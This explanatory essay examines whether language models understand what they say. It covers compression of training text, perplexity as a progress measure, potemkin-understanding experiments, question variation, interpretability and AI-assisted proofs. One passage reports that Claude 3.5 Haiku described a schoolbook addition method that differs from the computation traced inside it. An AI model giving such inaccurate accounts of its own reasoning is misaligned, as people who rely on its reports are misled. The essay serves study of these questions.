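The obvious test is to check whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading. Suppose a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text, giving 50 percent to the correct answer and spreading the other 50 percent evenly over twelve possible errors. Each error then gets about 4 percent, so the correct answer wins every comparison although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov instead calculated

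share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total probability of all possible errors),

which is 50 percent for a model that just copies the frequencies.

| Errors in the training text | Correct share, 86 million parameters | Correct share, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.9% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| Chosen by a visible digit in the problem | not tested | 43.4% |

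(The larger models had a different design and answered new problems, so the two columns are not directly comparable.)

Training favored correct answers over random errors only modestly. The misleading test would have put the smaller model's accuracy at 87.4 percent. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models did not favor correct answers. When a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that a model could learn to predict it, the share of correct answers fell below half. Krestnikov notes that this could also mean the models were less certain of the correct answer, not that they had moved towards the false one.

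These results fit the idea that compression favors truth over unpredictable errors, but Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown that compression is the cause. A more direct test used a false rule for multiplication that added a number from a table to the correct product. If the idea is right, training should filter out the false answers more strongly when the table is longer, because a longer table takes more bits to describe. Instead, the correct share fell from 55.6 percent with one entry in the table to 51.3 percent with 64. The one-entry rule is also an unexplained exception to the pattern in the table above, because training slightly favored the truth over it even though it is a consistent rule.

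A similar experiment with Wikipedia replaced names consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs did not prefer the true ones. Frequency mattered much more. In the mathematical texts, when 60 percent of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs.

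Scattered errors may still do little harm. A chatbot that always picks the most probable continuation will often give the correct answer if the errors differ from one another, even when half the training text is wrong. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 percent of test problems this way after training with random errors, but only 35.5 percent after training with a consistent false rule. All these models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and real falsehoods are neither purely random nor perfectly consistent. A popular misconception is probably closer to a consistent error, because many people repeat it in the same form.

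### Prediction loss as a yardstick

OpenAI now uses compression to track its progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He proposes perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options, and the loss is the logarithm of that number. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone predicting a coin toss.

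OpenAI measures the loss on its own program code, which it keeps out of the training text. This meets Gwern's main requirement because a model cannot have memorized the test. The measure does not penalize a model for its size. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

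*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Small changes in the loss can matter a great deal. A step in a proof or a line of code that few models can predict makes up a tiny part of any text, like the sums in the gigabyte above, so learning to predict it barely changes the average loss.

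Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training on text. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage where developers reward a model for good results, such as correct solutions to scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally.

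| Model | Loss after initial training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 compress text equally well, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 compresses text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140 but compress text almost equally well. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which had the extensive training in reasoning that o1 and o3 received, the model with the lower loss (better compression) does score higher. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide to what a model has absorbed from text, but a poor guide to how well the finished system can use it.

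A model that reasons in writing before it answers shows why compression and understanding can differ. It might solve a long multiplication digit by digit, yet give the correct product a low probability if it has to write the product immediately. The loss on a text measures only immediate predictions, and Pachocki confirms in his post that written reasoning does not reduce the model's perplexity.

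Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits that their models will not cross until the companies can monitor them well enough. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan also objects that developers could shift their loss figures by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI would not mean the same thing as a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic.

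Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much recent progress does not show up as lower loss. Among open models trained to reason, newer ones scored higher on a general capability index than older ones with the same perplexity after initial training. At fixed perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did among the best open models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Roughly half the open models' gain in ability therefore came with no improvement in compression, though Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

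## How to test whether a model has grasped what it says

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text on average, so it doesn't show whether the model understands inflation, sonnets or addition. To find out, we have to test the model on each subject. The most useful test is one that a system with only an approximate copy of its training text would probably fail.

Asking for a definition of inflation is a poor test by this standard, because a model can pass by blending any few definitions from its training text. A better question is what happens to prices in an invented country where half of all wages come as vouchers that expire after a month. Few systems could answer that well without understanding, so a good answer has a much higher likelihood ratio than a paraphrase. People who understand the subject should also be able to pass the test. If economists gave conflicting answers about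 the vouchers, a model's wrong answer would be little evidence about its understanding.

People already judge each other this way. Queloz and Beckmann point out that when someone succeeds under routine conditions but fails erratically once the conditions vary, we take this as evidence that the person doesn't understand. They think understanding is a matter of how a mind is organized, and that good performance is only evidence of it. The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks instead that understanding mathematics simply is mastery of the right moves, so a student who makes them reliably needs nothing more to understand it. Both views recommend much the same tests, but Queloz and Beckmann's also gives us a reason to look inside the system.

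### Explaining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyming scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then wrote lines that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that they didn't.

They begin with the question of why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that sorts texts into valid and invalid uses of the concept, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore rely on a keystone, a small set of questions S chosen so that

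if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every question in S right although f ≠ f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. For example, a program could store the sentence "a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables" and still classify poems as haiku by whether they mention frogs. An examiner wouldn't think to check for this, because people don't misunderstand haiku in this way, and a person who can state the rule can normally also recognize a haiku.

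The experiment covered 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept and then had to use it by classifying examples as true or false instances, writing examples that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they fit the concept or stopped fitting it. Some of the poems used as examples came from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum for signs of bias.

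The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The table shows how often some of them then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

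Mancoridis and colleagues report an overall classification rate of 0.55, which is twice the models' error rate. They double it so that a model that guesses scores 1. The models were wrong 27.5 percent of the time, whereas a model that had stored only the definitions and guessed would have been wrong half the time. These models therefore had some ability to apply the concepts, though much less than you would expect from their definitions.

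We can't tell from this how people would have done. Students, too, sometimes recite a definition and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but scores from people who took the same test would be more convincing. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Experts can calculate whether a strategy is dominant in a game, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a stranger on Reddit is committing the sunk cost fallacy.

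The rhyming example is also an imperfect test because a language model processes tokens rather than sounds, so it might grasp what ABAB means and still misjudge which words rhyme. A person who had learned English entirely from books could make the same mistake with "cough" and "though". But GPT-4o recognized that its lines didn't rhyme, so a lack of information about how the words sound can't fully explain its mistake.

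Another objection is that a single correct definition is too little evidence of understanding. We might not trust that a student who can state the quadratic formula understands it until we have seen the student use it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter exam in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before they assumed it understood the concept. This only modestly improved its results on ten further questions. However, answering all ten correctly is a demanding standard, since a model with a 95 percent chance of getting each one right would do so only about 60 percent of the time.

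They also tested whether models are consistent. Each model produced an example or counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate query, had to decide which it was. GPT-4o misjudged about 32 percent of its own examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 percent. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, misjudged only about 1.5 and 2 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed more than half of the editing tasks, so consistency didn't guarantee that a model could use a concept correctly.

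In another test, a model wrote new questions on a topic it had just answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. In one case, Claude was told that one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong. Across all models, the grade differed from what it should have been about 31 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because the test doesn't detect a misunderstanding that the model repeats when grading.

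This last measure is harder to interpret than the others because finding a subtle error can be harder than avoiding one. The models also wrote deliberately flawed answers, and a model that later failed to spot the flaw counted as misunderstanding the concept. This evidently measures something different from the test in which models judged their own examples. Gemini 2.0 was among the most consistent models on that test but had the worst score on this one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least consistent and had the best score.

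All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. But anyone can repeat the test with new examples in any subject where experts agree on the answers. For example, a teacher could test whether a chatbot understands inflation by asking it to sort twenty invented news items into those that describe inflation and those that describe a single price going up.

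### Changing the question

A model may have stored the answer to a well-known question, but it probably hasn't stored the answers to every variation on it. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 questions from a popular collection of grade-school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. The models of the time generally did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of versions to another.

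Such a drop helps us estimate how much of a score comes from memory. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 85 of 100 equally difficult altered ones. If every lost point came from a memorized answer, memory would account for only about five of the original 90. That estimate would be too high if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder, and too low if the changes were so slight that a memorized solution still worked with the new numbers plugged in.

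Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. These models had probably learned from the way people write school problems that the numbers are there to be used, which has no bearing on how many kiwis the boy has. The mistake shows that the model relied on the form of the question. It doesn't prove that the model can't reason, since some schoolchildren make the same mistake for the same reason.

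These results are now mainly of historical interest because models and training methods have changed so much. A more recent test, ARC-AGI-3, avoids familiar questions altogether. It puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, where the model has to discover by trial and error what its actions do and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

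A model can't pass by paraphrasing a web page, because no page describes the solution to a newly invented game. Once the style of a test is public, however, developers can train models on similar games. Some of the rise since March may come from such practice, and a model that had practised would need less ingenuity to get the same score, though it would still have to discover the rules of each new game. The test provides good evidence that current models can learn rules that nobody has explained to them. It provides little evidence about whether they understand economics, where a person can't just try an action and immediately see the result.

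We can find out whether a model has learned a general rule only by testing it on new cases, because a model that can memorize its training data may or may not have learned the rule. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorizing them. Networks of the same kind still did well on new pictures when trained on real labels, so the ability to memorize had not prevented them from learning the general pattern.

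Changing the question also works outside mathematics. Queloz and Beckmann discuss an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that predicting the end of a detective story requires some grasp of its facts, lies and motives. A model could sometimes succeed just by relying on genre conventions, such as making the least suspicious character the murderer. To rule this out, a tester could take a new story and change one clue, such as whether a door was locked, so that a different suspect must be guilty. A model that relied on genre would probably name the same person both times, while one that had followed the plot would change its answer.

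### Looking inside the model

Chiang took GPT-3's mistakes in arithmetic as a sign that it had not learned the underlying principles. A correct answer from a current chatbot doesn't prove that its model has learned them, because the chatbot may have used a calculator. Researchers can get better evidence by examining the calculation inside the model.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a simplified replica of the model from units that each respond mostly to one recognizable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. They traced which units contributed to an answer and checked their conclusions by suppressing or boosting the corresponding activity in the original model.

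When the model added 36 and 59, it used two pathways at the same time. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the last digit determines the answer.

The researchers also asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but it isn't how the model reached the answer. The model had learned to add from a huge number of examples, and to explain addition from texts in which people explain it.

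A teacher would give the answer and the explanation full marks, and the explanation is a good reason to believe that the sum is 95. But it is no evidence of how the model calculates, because a model that couldn't add might have learned the same sentences. People also misreport how they do things. An adult who just remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 may explain it as seven eights added together. Unlike a model that can't add, though, an adult who gives this explanation could usually do the sum that way.

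The model relied on a table of last digits, but it had still found a real regularity of arithmetic. A full table of sums for numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100, and people memorize much the same table at school. The model also used the same last-digit units in other settings, for example when the year of a journal article followed from its volume number, which would be surprising if it had merely stored sums from worksheets.

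The method is still odd. The estimate must stay within a range of ten however long the numbers are, so the pathway that produces it needs more precision as they get longer, whereas carrying works the same way for numbers of any length. This resembles the fractured understanding that Freeborn attributes to neural networks in general. Freeborn adds that their internal quantities often don't match the ones people use, which is also true here.

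Arithmetic is unusually easy to study this way because we know exactly which answers are right and which methods would produce them, so we can recognize a method when we find one. Nobody knows what an understanding of inflation would look like inside a network, and even a complete trace of one answer about interest rates might not settle whether the model understood it. The study still gives us reason to be cautious about any chatbot's account of how it reached a conclusion, since the account may be a paraphrase even if the conclusion is not.

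### Proofs that nobody had written

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced many new proofs, including some for problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. Because the proofs were new, the systems couldn't have paraphrased them from existing ones.

The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a version for general readers, in which the number of primes up to n is very close to the number expected if each whole number x were prime with an independent probability of 1/ln x. The difference never grows much faster than √n. Up to a million, there are 78,498 primes, about 130 fewer than this rule predicts, and √n is 1,000. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude and released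 the proof on 20 November 2026.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and that the theorem it proves exactly matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's standard mathematical library. Several independently written programs then checked the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules passed.

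Another new proof, from OpenAI, establishes that a quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists use such theories to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the proof by a committee of experts. The committee points out that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the theorem it proves is the one announced. OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

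These proofs are much harder to explain as blurred copies than a chatbot's essays are. An essay that blends two sources can contain several small mistakes and still read well, but one wrong step can ruin a proof. If a system with a blurred memory gets each step right with a probability of 0.99, it will get a whole 1,000-step proof right about once in 23,000 attempts. Chiang's idea of interpolation works well for a description of losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence, because almost any blend of the two will be funny, but a blend of two proofs is usually not a proof.

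#### Copying, search and recombination

A system might have found a result in an obscure paper that its users didn't know about. This is a real possibility for some of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of results and listed "rediscovery without citation" as a recurring pattern. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on. But they still treat the proof as new, and Claude had no finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy.

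Perhaps the systems tried so many things that some of them worked. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results, which is roughly one success in eleven if each group answers one problem. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, so computer-checked proofs are better evidence. Aaronson notes that several AI results have needed retraction, none of them with a Lean certificate.

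Trying 4,000 problems makes it more likely that some will suit the model, but each proof is still just as hard to find. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the system has to choose among ten equally plausible options at each one. That makes 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to search. Lean rejects illegal steps immediately, but it can't identify the many legal steps that don't lead to a proof. If the system could judge steps well enough to leave the equivalent of 1.1 options at each one, it would need only about 14,000 attempts. Search can therefore succeed only if something narrows the options enormously, and the ability to do that is a large part of what we mean by understanding a subject.

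*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different reply from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. With earlier results, people could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can say that Anthropic selected it afterwards because Claude had solved it.

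The objection that the proofs only recombine known ideas has more evidence behind it. Xie tried to separate new devices in OpenAI's proofs from combinations of old ones. Many of the 38 entries got the grade "new combination" or something close to it. One of these proofs applies a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to a question about groups, where Xie found no earlier use of it. Other entries got the grade "new", including a device in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Xie found no new theory comparable to the great frameworks of modern mathematics. The grades are provisional because an AI system read each proof and Xie did not search the literature exhaustively.

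If we accept the grades, they are evidence against the idea that the systems invent mathematics from nothing, but only weak evidence against understanding. Human mathematicians also spend most of their time combining known methods. To apply a theorem from one field in another, someone has to notice that its conditions hold there, even though the two fields use different words. We would credit a student who did this with understanding the theorem, and a system that had only learned how people usually write about the theorem would be unlikely to do it. Xie also used a lemma from one of the proofs to derive a further theorem, which suggests that at least some of these combinations are useful beyond the original problem.

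#### How much of the proof was Claude's

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about Claude's own abilities than it first appears. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he began with a simpler mathematical setting and steered the work towards another in which it might be possible to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

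We can't measure from this how much each contributed. OpenAI's October results are less famous but easier to attribute. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of work with those results, most of which came from a single prompt. A person who only types in a problem supplies none of the reasoning, so a correct proof is evidence about the system.

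Marcus also compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he calls a special-purpose use of brute force. The proof's length alone is a poor sign of brute force. Marcus's figure of 250,000 pages comes from Alpöge's announcement, and Alpöge later admitted that it was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary. Lean also needs details that a mathematician would skip, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Quanta quoted, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

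Alpöge released no paper that explains the proof, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distill its ideas. So a mathematician and a model used a great deal of number theory successfully without giving a readable explanation. Mancoridis and colleagues found the reverse in their models, which could explain concepts that they couldn't reliably use. People who can explain a concept can usually use it too, and vice versa, but with an AI system we need to test the two abilities separately.

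#### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics is well suited to this kind of test because a computer can distinguish a correct proof from one that only looks correct. Marcus thinks this also limits what we can learn from the proofs about AI in general. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which many people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, so Marcus doubts that the success will extend to them.

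Yudkowsky goes further and expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Both positions treat reliable checking as the deciding factor, and they differ mainly on how many subjects allow it. A program can run code to see whether it works, and researchers can test a predicted molecule in a laboratory, although this is slower and costs more. Economists can't check a claim about interest rates by rerunning a country's economy with a different rate.

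A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that an AI system can contribute to an argument that goes far beyond anything in its training text, which makes it hard to maintain that such systems only rephrase. But it gives no direct evidence about whether a chatbot understands its own account of inflation. To test that, we would still have to invent new cases, change the details, and have economists mark the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.
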